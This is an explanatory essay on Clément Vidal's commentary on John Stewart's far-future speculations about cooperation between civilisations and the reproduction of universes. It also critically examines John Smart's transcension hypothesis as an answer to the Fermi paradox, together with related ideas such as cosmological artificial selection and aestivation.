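# Clément Vidal on the far future of intelligent civilisations, and John Smart's transcension hypothesis

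## What is Vidal's paper about, and how is John Smart connected with it?

*Analysis of Some Speculations Concerning the Far-Future of Intelligent Civilizations* is a four-page paper by Clément Vidal, a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. It comments on *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe* (2010), an article by John Stewart, an Australian writer on evolution. Stewart argues that life tends to organise itself into larger and larger cooperative groups, and that humanity may have a part to play in the development of the universe as a whole. Vidal says he agrees with most of this, but he focuses on points where they differ, including whether civilisations around different stars would ever gain enough from working together to justify the effort.

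Vidal's commentary does not mention John Smart, but Smart's ideas enter the exchange through John Stewart's article. Smart is a futurist who proposed the transcension hypothesis, the claim that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser forms and end in black-hole-like states, out of everyone else's sight. He offers it as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the arguments that other civilisations should be common and the absence of any sign of them. The commentary does not mention this paradox either. Readers easily confuse Smart with Stewart because both are named John, have similar surnames, write about the place of intelligence in cosmic history, and belong to Vidal's circle. Vidal thanks each of them as "my colleague and friend" in the acknowledgements of *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), the collection in which the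 commentary first appeared.

### The Paris conference and its papers

Vidal and Smart got in touch in 2007. Vidal writes in the preface to the collection that they had noticed that the cosmos as a whole is studied mostly by theoretical physicists, whose work does not connect with life, intelligence or technology. In 2008 they founded a research community, Evo Devo Universe, to make that connection.

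The name Evo Devo Universe comes from evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo". Members use "evolutionary" for changes that nobody could predict and "developmental" for changes that reliably reach the same end. Identical twins are the usual example, because they differ in many small, unpredictable ways but grow through the same stages into the same kind of body. The community's founding question is whether the universe goes through something like those stages. The community still exists, with about 120 scholars on its mailing list and a meeting in Siena in 2025.

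Its first conference took place in Paris on 8 and 9 October 2008, with money from the city's Complex Systems Institute. Stewart came from Australia for it, and in his article he counts the conference as an evolutionary milestone for the planet. Vidal then edited the papers. He sent them to referees and afterwards invited open peer commentary, in which a journal prints an article together with critics' comments and the author's reply. Two of the twelve commentaries concerned Stewart's article, one by Vidal himself and one by Franc Rottiers of Ghent University.

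The whole collection went online in December 2009. *Foundations of Science* printed Stewart's article in 2010 (volume 15) and the commentaries and Stewart's reply in 2012 (volume 17), so Vidal's four-page commentary circulates under two dates. Stewart thanks both Vidal and Smart for comments on an earlier draft. The exchange is therefore among people who had already read each other's work and who share most of their premises, so its mildness should not count as evidence that those premises are sound.

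### Stewart's argument

Stewart begins with an old problem in biology. A creature that spends resources on helping others and gets nothing back will lose out to one that accepts help and gives none. Biologists have long known of exceptions, such as help between relatives or the trading of favours, where the benefit returns to the helper. Stewart thinks these arrangements are too rare and too easy for cheats to break to explain the largest steps, in which single cells formed bodies and animals formed societies.

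His own explanation relies on what he calls managers or, more technically, "evolvable constraints". A manager is anything that has power over the members of a group and can itself evolve. The DNA in every cell of an animal's body is a manager, and so is a government. A manager can suppress cheating. It can also pass part of the gains from cooperation back to the members who produced them, so that helping becomes the best policy even for a purely self-interested member. Because the manager keeps a share of the gains, managers that organise cooperation well do better than those that organise it badly.

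From this, Stewart concludes that evolution has a direction. A bigger cooperative has more resources and can survive a wider range of shocks. A group with more evolvability is better at discovering effective adaptations, so it can respond better to whatever comes next. Size and evolvability help almost anywhere, unlike thick fur, which helps only in the cold, so when a practical way to increase either one evolves, it tends to last. Stewart sees this trend in the history of life, from self-copying molecules to simple cells, complex cells, many-celled organisms and societies, and then among humans from family groups to tribes, city states and so on. He allows that the trend often stalls or reverses, because it depends on blind trial and error.

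How strong is this? Stewart calls the case for the trend "very strong". The mechanism does answer the traditional complaint that talk of direction in evolution smuggles in a purpose, because each step follows from ordinary selection. It does not tell us how powerful the tendency is. An improvement spreads only when it brings in more than it costs, and Stewart offers no measure of how often that happens. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years, most of them without joining anything larger. Rottiers, in *What and that humans do*, makes a more philosophical complaint: Stewart presents the trajectory as something humanity has discovered, when it is one perspective among several that people could take on the same history. (The journal version bears the title *Participating in the Meaning of Life, a Contributor's Critique* (2012).)

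Stewart next extends the trend into the future. On Earth it would lead to a global society, with worldwide institutions that keep markets working and suppress war and cross-border pollution. Cooperation would then spread into the solar system and beyond. He expects this to happen mostly by linking up with civilisations that arose elsewhere, and less by "empire building", because each partner would gain from the other's knowledge and technology. This depends on other civilisations existing. Stewart sees nothing special about Earth that would make them unlikely, though he adds that scientists have reached no consensus. He is extrapolating from a single planet, and there is no precedent for cooperation spreading beyond it.

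The boldest part of the article concerns the universe itself and draws on fine-tuning, the observation that slightly different physical constants would seem to make life very unlikely. In *Fine-Tuning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Simon Friederich gives the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, as one example. If it had been more than about 50 per cent stronger, almost all hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. The extent of fine-tuning is disputed. The physicist Fred Adams, whom Friederich discusses, thinks the habitable range of constants is quite wide, and Gough (2026), in *Life, but Not as We Know It*, objects that people who argue from fine-tuning systematically neglect the question of what "life" means.

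Several writers have proposed that, if the tuning is real, the universe is more like an organism with a life cycle than a machine. In this picture, intelligent beings in an earlier universe made ours and set its constants so that life would arise. Life here will spread, learn, and eventually make new universes with constants it chooses, and the cycle will repeat. Stewart credits this picture to a handful of writers, including Smart and Vidal. He adds that parent universes might keep passing knowledge to their offspring after birth, as human parents do, instead of leaving them only a set of constants.

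Stewart writes that it is "far too early" to treat the developmental hypotheses as more than possibilities. He names other explanations of fine-tuning that don't require a cosmic life cycle, such as the existence of a very large number of universes with different constants, a few of which suit life by chance. He also mentions the idea that our universe is a simulation.

Vidal's commentary gives the heat death as a motive for making a universe, which Stewart's article does not. The heat death is a far-future state in which the universe has no usable energy left and life as we know it cannot go on. Cosmologists still expect something of the kind. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives a "Big Freeze", with exponential expansion, as the current standard model's prediction. Some recent data suggest that dark energy, which drives the expansion, may be weakening, but according to *ΛCDM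 in a courtroom* (2026), the universe also expands forever in the leading model with changing dark energy, only more slowly.

### Choosing before knowing

In Stewart's account, competition drives the process until a global society forms, as larger and more evolvable groups beat the others. A global society has no competitor within reach, so this pressure stops. What happens next depends on what its members want, and their wants come from a past in which food, sex and status mattered for survival. Such a society could "vegetate" on its home planet indefinitely, using its technology, including artificial intelligence, to serve what Stewart calls stone-age desires. The process continues only if people decide to continue it, and Stewart does not think an intellectual decision would be enough. People would also have to train themselves out of some of their inherited motives, and he looks to contemplative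 traditions for techniques that could help.

Stewart also thinks civilisations should commit themselves before they know whether any cosmic process exists, and his reasoning is a kind of wager. If the universe is developing towards reproduction, a civilisation that has built up its knowledge and reach can take part, while one that waited for proof may have let the process stall. If there is no such process, the civilisation has lost nothing that lasts, because the effects of anything else it might have done would also have disappeared eventually. Stewart starts from a value he expects any species at this stage to hold already, the wish for its life to have meaning in some larger context, and asks what that wish requires. He therefore denies that he is deriving values from bare facts.

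Stewart's argument depends heavily on the idea that temporary goods count for nothing. Someone who thinks a century of happy lives is worth having, even if no trace of it survives the heat death, will see a real loss in diverting resources to a project that may not exist. The cosmic process Stewart describes is also only one of many conceivable ones, and a different process might call for different preparations. His advice to learn more, grow more capable and find others is general enough to reduce this difficulty, but it doesn't remove it.

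Stewart (2026) takes this up directly in *The meaning of life in a universe whose ultimate origins are unknown*. He accepts that there may be infinitely many hypotheses about the universe's origin, including "innumerable 'God hypotheses'", and that current knowledge refutes none of them. He applies methods for deciding rationally under radical uncertainty and finds that they broadly support his earlier conclusion, so the wager is still central to his position sixteen years later.

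### Where Smart comes in

Stewart's preprint, *The meaning of life in a developing universe* (2009), lists three texts by Smart in its references, including *Answering the Fermi Paradox*. Stewart uses them in two places, apart from a passing citation.

One is his survey of developmental hypotheses, which describes what Smart then called the developmental singularity, the dense, local end state of intelligence. Smart accepts much of the life-cycle picture, including the making of new universes, but he thinks a civilisation gets there by packing its intelligence into less and less space, without first joining a universe-wide union of civilisations. Stewart reports that Smart thinks the hypothesis's great strength is how simply it explains the Fermi paradox. On this hypothesis, we see no other civilisations because they vanish from view soon after they reach roughly our stage.

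The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Crawford (2026) notes in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that others later turned the question into a paradox, and gives the modern reasoning behind it. Rocky planets in our galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average. If life is common and technology takes as long to appear as it did here, other technological species should have an average head start on us of about 2.5 billion years, yet we see no trace of them.

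Not everyone finds the silence surprising. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled the chance that a signal would have reached us in the 65 years or so that we have been able to notice one. If planets typically take as long as Earth did to produce a technological species, the median chance was below 6 per cent. This makes the lack of signals less puzzling, but it does not explain why nobody seems to have taken over the Earth at any time in its history, which is the part of the paradox that Crawford finds most telling.

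This matters for Stewart too, because if the universe were full of expanding, cooperative civilisations, we might expect to have noticed some sign of them. He offers the beginnings of an answer when he suggests in passing that other civilisations would probably not contact a planet until its inhabitants had reached a certain level of development. Crawford discusses a related idea, the "zoo hypothesis", which holds that other civilisations are deliberately hiding from us, and points out that there is no evident reason why many independent civilisations should all follow the same rule. Stewart could reply that civilisations which expand will have converged on similar goals, but that is again his extrapolation from one planet.

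The article also presents Smart as an opponent. When Stewart asks whether cooperation will keep growing outwards, he gives as the main alternative Smart's view that the important trend is towards denser and more efficient computation, which stays local. They disagree less than this suggests, because by Stewart's account Smart accepts that civilisations would gain from pooling their knowledge, but expects them to do it in confined places such as black holes. Stewart also cites the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who had criticised earlier arguments for expansion, and says this criticism does not apply to his own argument. He does not choose between his view and Smart's, because he thinks nobody can at our present level of knowledge.

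Vidal also criticises this outward growth in his commentary. He could have used Smart's ideas, but he instead asks what the travel would cost and how long a reply would take.

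## Which of Stewart's speculations did Vidal dispute, and how did Stewart reply?

Vidal disputes five of Stewart's speculations: that cooperation will keep growing beyond the Earth, that our universe may belong to larger processes, that the tuning of universes improves with each generation, that universes might send each other knowledge, and that a civilisation would want to take part in all this. He calls the disagreements relatively minor. Some are, but his objection to growing cooperation challenges a central claim of Stewart's article. Stewart answers each point in *The Future of Life and What it Means for Humanity*, his reply printed with the commentaries.

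### Three kinds of speculation

Vidal first sorts speculations into three kinds. He calls a speculation scientific if there is good reason to expect that evidence will one day support or refute it. A philosophical speculation builds on scientific knowledge and philosophical principles to answer one of philosophy's basic questions. Anything that goes beyond both is fictional.

Vidal defines "fictional" speculations only as those that fail the tests for the other two categories, and the philosophical category is so broad that it's hard to say what should fail. In his doctoral thesis, *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he adds that fictional speculations belong to science fiction and counterfactual history, and that their main aim is to entertain. That does provide a test, but it doesn't fit the ideas he calls fictional, because neither Stewart nor the philosophers who ask whether we live in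 a simulation are trying to entertain anyone. In practice Vidal uses "fictional" for ideas that he thinks make no difference to anything, which is a different objection and needs its own argument.

A speculation can also change category. *The Beginning and the End* gives the example of Giordano Bruno, a sixteenth-century philosopher who held that there are other solar systems. This was a philosophical speculation in his day, because nobody knew whether instruments could ever check it. Better telescopes made it a scientific one, and it stopped being a speculation in 1992, when astronomers found the first planets around other stars. Bruno also believed that a substance called aether fills the universe, an idea scientists have since abandoned. Several of Stewart's replies depend on the hope that his speculations will be confirmed, as Bruno's claim about other solar systems was, and not abandoned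 like the aether.

### Cooperation across great distances

Vidal classes the spread of cooperation into space as a scientific speculation, because we will probably learn whether it is possible. He doubts that it would pay, pointing out that people have gone to the Moon only a handful of times because the trip is very expensive and brings back little. He also doubts that it would work, because partners would wait years or far longer for an answer. Even light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star and 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Some physicists have suggested wormholes, or shortcuts through space, but nobody knows whether they exist or whether a message could pass through one.

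On the cost, Stewart concedes that humanity's present desires may not motivate expansion. He points to the change of motives that his article calls for, and adds that people would have to reshape the economy to pay for the effort. This doesn't answer Vidal's question of whether the returns would cover the expense, because changing what people want doesn't change the returns. By Stewart's own account of evolution, larger groups win only when their advantages outweigh their disadvantages, so he needs some estimate of the benefits of an interstellar partnership. He lists kinds of benefit, such as a wider division of labour and more power over large events, but doesn't estimate their size.

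Stewart's answer on distance is better. He argues that in every step to a larger organisation, coordination between members has been slower than the processes inside them, and that this has never stopped such steps. The cells in human bodies, which descend from free-living microbes, now take part in activities that span the globe. He adds that the jump in size from such a cell to a planetary organisation is broadly comparable to that from a planetary organisation to the solar system.

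That comparison understates his case. A bacterium is about a millionth of a metre long, and the Earth is some ten trillion times wider. The solar system out to Neptune is less than a million times wider than the Earth. Judged by size alone, life has already made a jump far bigger than that from the Earth to the nearest star, and not much smaller than that from the Earth to the whole galaxy.

But Vidal's objection concerns communication delays, and size is a poor guide to those. Neither man works out the delays. Light crosses half the Earth's circumference in about 0.07 seconds, while a person needs roughly 0.2 seconds to react to something they see, so a signal can reach anyone on Earth in less time than they take to respond to it. A message to the nearest star and its answer take about 8.4 years, which allows a person about nine exchanges in a lifetime. In the human body, a nerve signal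 gets from head to foot in a few hundredths of a second, and many of the cells it coordinates live for weeks or years. In the earlier transitions that Stewart relies on, the delay stayed short compared with the members' lives. In a union of stars it would not, unless the members lived very much longer or more slowly than we do. For members who thought a thousand times faster than humans, 8.4 years would feel like 8,400, which counts in favour of Smart's expectation that intelligence stays local.

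How serious this objection is for Stewart depends on what the partners want to do together. Shared knowledge is still useful if it arrives four years late, but policing does not work well with such a delay. Stewart's whole mechanism depends on managers who catch cheats and reward contributors, and a manager at one star would learn of cheating at the next one after four years and need at least another four to respond. Local managers could do the work, but then it is less clear that the two stars form one organisation. Within the solar system the problem nearly disappears, because a signal takes only about four hours to reach Neptune. Stewart's argument therefore holds up for a civilisation spread around its own sun, but Vidal's objection still applies to the linking of civilisations from different stars, which is what Stewart's article mainly predicts.

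### Processes larger than the universe

Stewart had written that an intelligence could never know whether it had found the largest process, because a larger one might lie behind it. Vidal compares this to an endless tower of turtles and tells readers not to worry about it. He relies on the philosopher Leibniz's identity of indiscernibles, the principle that two things with exactly the same properties are the same thing. If we have no way to distinguish the reality we know from the supposed larger one, Vidal concludes, they are identical, and the hypothesis is useless until somebody finds a property that only the larger reality could have. He treats the idea that we live in a computer simulation the same way and calls both fictional.

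Stewart replies that whether anyone can distinguish the two depends on their knowledge and technology at the time. Living things might later find ways to detect a larger process, and its nature could affect how they should act if they want to survive.

The disagreement depends on two meanings of "indistinguishable". Something may be indistinguishable to us now, as a good forgery is to an untrained buyer, or indistinguishable in principle, so that no observer inside our universe could ever tell the difference. Leibniz's principle covers neither case, because it concerns the properties things have, whether or not anyone can detect them. A larger process, if one exists, has at least one property that the known universe lacks, since it contains the known universe as a part. To get from "we cannot tell" to "there is no difference", Vidal would need the further premise that undetectable properties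 do not count, and he doesn't argue for it.

Vidal seems to have later adopted a more modest version of this objection. In *The Future of Scientific Simulations*, Vidal (2008) had already used Leibniz's principle against the simulation hypothesis, together with what he calls the hardware problem, which asks what physical device the simulation would run on and whether there is an infinite stack of such devices. In *The Beginning and the End*, he keeps the hardware problem but drops Leibniz's principle. He instead cites the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's definition of information as a difference that makes a difference, and objects that the simulation hypothesis is uninformative because it changes nothing in theory or practice. This objection says that the hypothesis is useless, without claiming that two things are identical, and it is fair when made against a process that is undetectable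 in principle.

Vidal's objection fails against a process that merely hasn't been detected yet, as his own work shows. In his thesis, he proposes a search for signs that an intelligence made our universe, and he regards the question as open in principle to scientific investigation. An intelligence in a parent universe would be part of the same kind of larger process that he dismisses in Stewart. However, Stewart's reply gives no reason to expect that such a process will ever be detected, so his idea does not meet Vidal's standard for a scientific speculation, though "philosophical" would be a fairer label for it than "fictional".

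### Does the tuning improve?

Stewart's survey of the life-cycle picture of the universe includes the claim that the tuning improves as the cycle repeats. Vidal shares the general picture but rejects this claim.

Vidal argues that if each universe is better tuned than its parent, we face a regress. Universes must get simpler and worse tuned the further back we go, yet each had to contain intelligent life, or it could not have made the next. We started by asking why our universe suits life, and now we have to ask the same about a much earlier one that had no skilled makers to help it. Vidal adds that the cycle doesn't need any improvement, only universes that reproduce and whose offspring can reproduce in turn.

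Stewart agrees that intelligent tuning cannot explain the tuning of universes that came before intelligence. He replies that this does not rule the hypothesis out, and that life will need to investigate it to learn what its survival requires. Both statements are true, but the concession weakens his case more than he admits. Fine-tuning was one of the main observations that made the developmental picture attractive, and it supports the hypothesis less if the first case of tuning is left unexplained.

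Biologists explain the human eye as having evolved from simpler eyes. This does more than move the problem back a step, because a patch of light-sensitive cells is much easier to account for than an eye with a lens. The same reasoning would help Stewart if a crude universe with very loosely set constants could produce a little intelligence. But if the constants are as finely tuned as Stewart supposes, there are no crude but habitable universes to start from, and Vidal's regress objection holds.

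### Messages from a parent universe

Stewart also suggested that a parent universe might keep teaching its offspring after birth. Vidal finds this idea exciting and counts it as both scientific and philosophical, but he expects physics to forbid it. If the new universe is a wholly disconnected region of space and time, nothing that happens in the parent can affect it, so the parent cannot send it messages.

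Vidal's conclusion follows mostly because his supposition already contains it. Physicists have no established theory of how a universe could produce another, so nobody can say whether the separation would be complete. The argument also does not address the moment when the new universe is born. *The Beginning and the End* notes that several writers have speculated that an advanced civilisation could transfer information into a baby universe. Vidal's reasoning allows this kind of inheritance if the information is built in before the connection closes, but it rules out the continuing instruction that Stewart imagines.

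Stewart concedes that current physics seems to support Vidal, but replies that our science is only a couple of hundred years old, that life may have billions of years to learn more, and that the benefits would be so large that somebody will surely try. His original article makes a similar point by citing Lord Kelvin's confident proof, in 1895, that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Kelvin's mistake is a poor parallel, because birds were already flying in 1895 and nobody has seen a message from another universe. An appeal to future physics could also be used to defend any idea, so while it is a reason not to declare such communication impossible, it doesn't make it likely. A strong wish to communicate doesn't make communication more feasible either.

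### Why make a universe at all?

The last of the five points is closer to an addition than an objection. Stewart thinks civilisations need a motive for taking part in a cosmic process. Vidal replies that even certainty about the process would supply only part of the motive, and he names two other sources: the values Stewart ascribes to mature civilisations, and the heat death of the universe. Those values affirm life and look for meaning, and Vidal connects them with a wish to survive indefinitely.

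Vidal had made the heat death central to his thinking in 2008. When the Sun swells into a red giant, in about 6 billion years, our descendants could move to another star. But galaxies will eventually run out of the hydrogen they need to make new stars, and even very massive black holes should evaporate in about 10<sup>98</sup> years. Other endings are possible, such as a collapse of the universe, but in the commentary he says none would let life as we know it continue indefinitely. He suggests that a universe might deal with ageing as organisms do, by reproducing.

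Vidal answers the complaint that this is too far off to worry about by pointing to climate change, which few people took seriously a few decades ago. Then fast and plentiful information from around the world gave people a picture of the planet as a whole, and governments began to act. He expects a similar awareness to grow from our understanding of the cosmos.

The analogy shows how a remote-sounding problem can become a public concern, but climate change already harms people, we know broadly what to do about it, and every year of delay makes it worse. None of this is true of the heat death, where a civilisation could wait a million years before starting and lose almost nothing. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a paper on what it calls applied cosmology, also argues that the long-term fate of the universe could become a practical issue, and much sooner for a community that wants to maximise its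 creative potential. This reason for urgency will persuade only those who share the ambition to use the universe's resources fully.

Stewart says that Vidal "makes a strong case" and extends it to all large-scale threats, including nuclear war, asteroids and global warming. He adds that a civilisation content to vegetate at home will probably not last. The two agree less closely than this suggests, because an asteroid gives people a reason to build defences or settle elsewhere, while only a threat to the entire universe gives them a reason to make another universe.

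Vidal's motive is also hard to reconcile with his previous objection. If nothing can pass from one universe to its offspring, the makers of a new universe will die in the old one, and their wish to survive indefinitely will not be met. *The Beginning and the End* deals with this by changing the aim from preserving the memory of any one civilisation to rescuing cosmic evolution as a whole. Vidal thinks a wise civilisation would identify with that whole. Perhaps it would, as parents value children who outlive them, but this is an ethical ideal, and it is much more demanding than the ordinary wish to stay alive.

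### Cosmological artificial selection

These remarks draw on Vidal's own version of the life-cycle picture, which he calls cosmological artificial selection. He developed it in another article in the same collection, building on earlier versions by the physicist Louis Crane, the cosmologist Edward Harrison and the writer James Gardner.

It starts from the physicist Lee Smolin's theory that black holes produce new universes whose constants differ slightly from those of their parents. Universes with more black holes leave more offspring, so after many generations most universes have constants that favour black holes. Vidal objects that life is only a by-product in this account, and that Smolin doesn't say how offspring inherit their parents' constants. He also sees a tension with fine-tuning, because if small changes to the constants usually ruin a universe, small random changes at each birth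 should usually produce failures.

Vidal therefore replaces chance with intelligence. A civilisation would first learn enough physics to simulate whole universes. It would run simulations with many different constants, choose a set that leads to complex life, and then make a real universe with those constants, possibly using a black hole. The name comes from animal breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce and get results much faster than nature does. Vidal explains what intelligence contributes using the mathematician John von Neumann's analysis of a machine that copies itself. Such a machine needs a blueprint, a factory to carry it out, a reproducer to copy the blueprint and a controller to run the process. The constants are the blueprint and the universe is the factory. Intelligence is the reproducer, because it works out the constants through science. Vidal describes the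 controller only as "a cosmic process, aiming at universe reproduction", and does not explain what that process is.

Early simulations may undermine part of the motivation for cosmological artificial selection. The physicist Victor Stenger simulated 100 universes by varying four constants at random over ten orders of magnitude, and in most of them stars lived long enough to make heavy elements. Vidal welcomes this as a first step but notes that it doesn't show whether planets, life or intelligence would follow. If fuller simulations produced life in almost every universe, cosmological artificial selection would have little fine-tuning left to explain, though the heat death would still be a reason to attempt it.

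Rüdiger Vaas, a philosopher at the University of Giessen, criticised the proposal in his own commentary, *Cosmological Artificial Selection: Creation out of Something?* He points out that nobody knows whether anyone can physically make a universe, and that simulating one is no substitute, since a simulated river "doesn't make anything wet" and the computer would perish with the universe that houses it. His major objection is that the makers must have come from somewhere, and if they arose naturally in a universe that suited life, then that universe's tuning needs explaining. Vidal used nearly the same regress against Stewart. Vaas adds that good explanations usually account for complex things by simpler ones, whereas cosmic engineers are more complex than the universe they are supposed to explain.

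Vidal accepts much of this. He says that if the only question is why the constants have their values, Smolin's theory is "much better" than his own. But he defends cosmological artificial selection as an answer to two further questions as well: what intelligence means in the universe and how it could survive indefinitely. Breadth has some value in philosophy, but answering three questions together does not make the answer to the first more probable, and somebody who doubts that intelligence has a cosmic meaning will not count an answer to the second in the theory's favour.

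Vidal tries to escape the regress by suggesting a cycle with no first universe and no improvement from one universe to the next. There is then no early, untuned universe to explain, and he is right that an infinite regress need not be a contradiction. But we can still ask why there is an endless chain of universes with life rather than one without it. And if the constants never improve, the comparison with breeding is much weaker, because breeding produces improvement. Vidal admits that a cycle without progress is at odds with what we know of cosmic evolution, in which complexity has grown.

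He also offers a weaker version, in which intelligent life makes universes in the future, with no claim about how ours began. The regress and the complaint about complex makers do not apply to this version, because it only proposes a very distant engineering project and no longer explains the constants of our own universe. Vaas accepts that success in such a project would also change the argument about the past, because if we could make a universe, it would be odd to suppose that ours was the first in which anyone had done so.

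## What does Smart's transcension hypothesis claim, and does it explain the Fermi paradox?

John Smart's transcension hypothesis claims that every civilisation shrinks into something like a black hole soon after inventing radio. We would then hear nothing from other civilisations, however many there have been. This would explain the Fermi paradox, but only if almost no civilisation ever does anything else, and Smart has little evidence that the pattern is so universal.

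### From 2002 to 2012

Smart published the idea in 2002, in *Answering the Fermi Paradox*. Prisco (2002) summarised it for a mailing list that June, in *Practical Cosmology*. In his summary, soon after a civilisation becomes able to contact others or to expand, it learns how to leave space and time for a more attractive environment and does so.

In that version, a civilisation leaves because it has found somewhere better. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, a chapter of NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, Smart (2009) made the departure more like growing up. He treated the universe as having a life cycle and still used his older name for the idea, the developmental singularity. *Acta Astronautica* published his article *The transcension hypothesis* in 2012. On the website of his Acceleration Studies Foundation, Smart describes a draft of the article as an update of the 2002 paper.

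The strength of the claim varies even within the 2012 article. In the subtitle, Smart says that advanced civilisations "invariably" leave our universe, but in the abstract he says only that transcension "might also contribute" to solving the Fermi paradox. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it leaves part of the paradox unexplained.

### How a civilisation ends up in a black hole

Smart starts from the distinction between evolution and development that gave the Evo Devo Universe community its name. He thinks about 95 per cent of what happens in the universe is evolutionary and the rest is developmental.

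Smart's main candidate for a developmental trend is STEM compression, where STEM stands for space, time, energy and matter. He argues that the most complex things in the universe have appeared in smaller and smaller places, and have done more with less of all four. He regards the human brain, with its 100 trillion connections, as the densest computer known today. Each kind of computer eventually stops improving, but a denser kind takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

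In the next step of his argument, Smart expects post-biological intelligence within a few generations, and he thinks people will merge with it through digital assistants that gradually come to stand in for them. In 2009 he forecast that conversational software, built by statistical methods, would arrive in the following decade. That was roughly right, if a few years early, but a forecast about near-term technology gives little support to the later steps in his argument.

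Smart thinks future engineers might build at scales far smaller than molecular machines, because an atom is 25 powers of ten larger than the Planck length, the scale at which current theories of space and time break down. Ordinary computers would still have a maximum density, and a civilisation that reached it could only become denser by moving into a black hole. Smart cites early estimates that a civilisation like ours could reach this limit in hundreds of years rather than thousands.

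Smart thinks civilisations would want to be near a black hole because it would be the best possible computer and a good source of energy. It would also allow one-way travel into the future, because time passes more slowly close to it. In 50 to 100 billion years, our galaxy and its neighbours will have collapsed into a single large galaxy, and Smart expects the black holes inside it to merge. Civilisations that had developed separately could then compare what they had learned, and compete or combine, before making the next universe. He compares this to the eggs that compete in a human ovary each month.

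Smart also argues that staying outside would become dull because there would be little new to discover. He cites the astronomer Martin Harwit, who in 1981 used how often known kinds of astronomical object turned up again to estimate how many kinds remained to be found. On that estimate, astronomers could have found nearly all of these phenomena by about 2200.

### What we should see

Smart makes several predictions for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Young civilisations should leak radio and television signals for a short time and then reliably stop. In 2009 he called these signals "radio fossils". Immature civilisations might also send brief broadcasts or do subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies. In 2012 he added that the light from their planets should also disappear, and that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy,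 where civilisations are older and have already gone.

Most of these observations would fit other explanations equally well. Vinn (2026) points out in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that the Earth's own radio leakage peaked in the middle of the twentieth century and has declined since, because transmitters have become more efficient and better aimed. A civilisation could therefore go quiet without transcending. Living planets might also be scarce in the inner galaxy because stars explode more often there. The vanishing planet is a better test. A planet that became a black hole would keep its mass and its gravitational pull on its star, so astronomers could in principle distinguish it from one that had been destroyed. But the change would happen only once in a planet's history, and astronomers would have to be observing the planet at the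 time.

Smart also predicts that advanced civilisations will not send messages. They are too far apart, and transcend too quickly, for a conversation. A one-way message would make its receivers more like its senders, reducing the variety that makes the eventual merger worthwhile. He concludes that every advanced civilisation will discover an ethical rule against broadcasting, which is his version of the zoo hypothesis. He expects future information theory to prove that one-way messages always reduce variety. Without that proof, the claim is doubtful, since a society that learns of a foreign idea can also combine it with its own ideas and produce something new to both societies.

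On Earth, the only planet we can check, someone has already broken the rule against signalling to other stars. From 1999 the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev used a radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars, without asking anyone's permission. Smart describes this in a 2021 essay for the website Centauri Dreams. He can reply that we are still a young civilisation, and his hypothesis allows for brief signals from young civilisations. But Zaitsev's messages show how easily a few people can act against whatever their civilisation as a whole might prefer.

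### Is a black hole a good place to think?

Smart bases his claim about computing on the work of the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated the limits of any physical computer. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules if all its mass counts as energy, so its limit is about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

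The formula contains no term for size, so a kilogram spread through a room has the same limit as a kilogram squeezed into a black hole. Compression therefore doesn't increase the number of operations, but it does shorten the delays between parts of the computer. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth. A black hole with the Earth's mass would be less than two centimetres wide, and light would cross that distance in about one 700-millionth of the time. Smart stresses that in a black hole a signal would get from one side to the other in about the time of a single operation, so no part of the computer would have to wait for another. Shorter delays are valuable when each step of a calculation depends on the one before, but they matter much less for work that can be divided among many processors.

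Compressing a computer also reduces how much it can store. By Lloyd's figures, a one-kilogram computer could store about 10<sup>31</sup> bits at a volume of one litre, but only about 10<sup>16</sup> as a black hole.

This weakens the argument that compression would keep civilisations at home. A civilisation that wants to perform more operations needs more energy, and nearly all the energy in the galaxy is around other stars. Better technology makes that energy more valuable, because each joule can then power more operations. On Earth so far, chips have shrunk for decades while the total power they use has grown. Smart's trend is real if it means that each operation needs fewer resources, but his conclusion requires civilisations to want fewer resources in total.

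The argument from time travel has a different problem. Smart writes that for an intelligence inside a black hole, the history of the outside universe would pass in almost no time. In general relativity, this is true of someone who hovers just outside the edge. Someone who falls in sees only a limited stretch of outside history. In a non-rotating black hole, they soon reach the centre, within about 15 millionths of a second if the black hole has the mass of the Sun. Nobody could wait inside for a merger 50 billion years away unless a future theory of gravity changes these results. Smart often says "black-hole-like", which may allow for hovering, but a civilisation outside the edge has not left the universe and could still be visible.

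A civilisation that runs on computers could skip ahead more easily by slowing them down or switching them off for a while, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) observe in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They suggest that advanced civilisations are doing this now. Their "aestivation hypothesis" is named after the biological term for sleeping through a hot summer.

The aestivation hypothesis relies on a thermodynamic limit. Erasing one bit of information requires at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Empty space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will eventually cool to about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees, when the same energy could erase some 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits. An early civilisation might therefore spread out, secure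 its supplies and lie dormant until the universe is colder.

In a 2019 reply, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argued that a computer does not have to dump its disorder into empty space. The universe today is full of systems that are far from maximum disorder, and a civilisation could transfer its unwanted bits to them, one for one, at any time, so it would gain nothing by waiting for the universe to cool. The reply is convincing, and Sandberg and colleagues had themselves noted that some other kind of ordered reservoir could be used instead of energy to remove unwanted bits.

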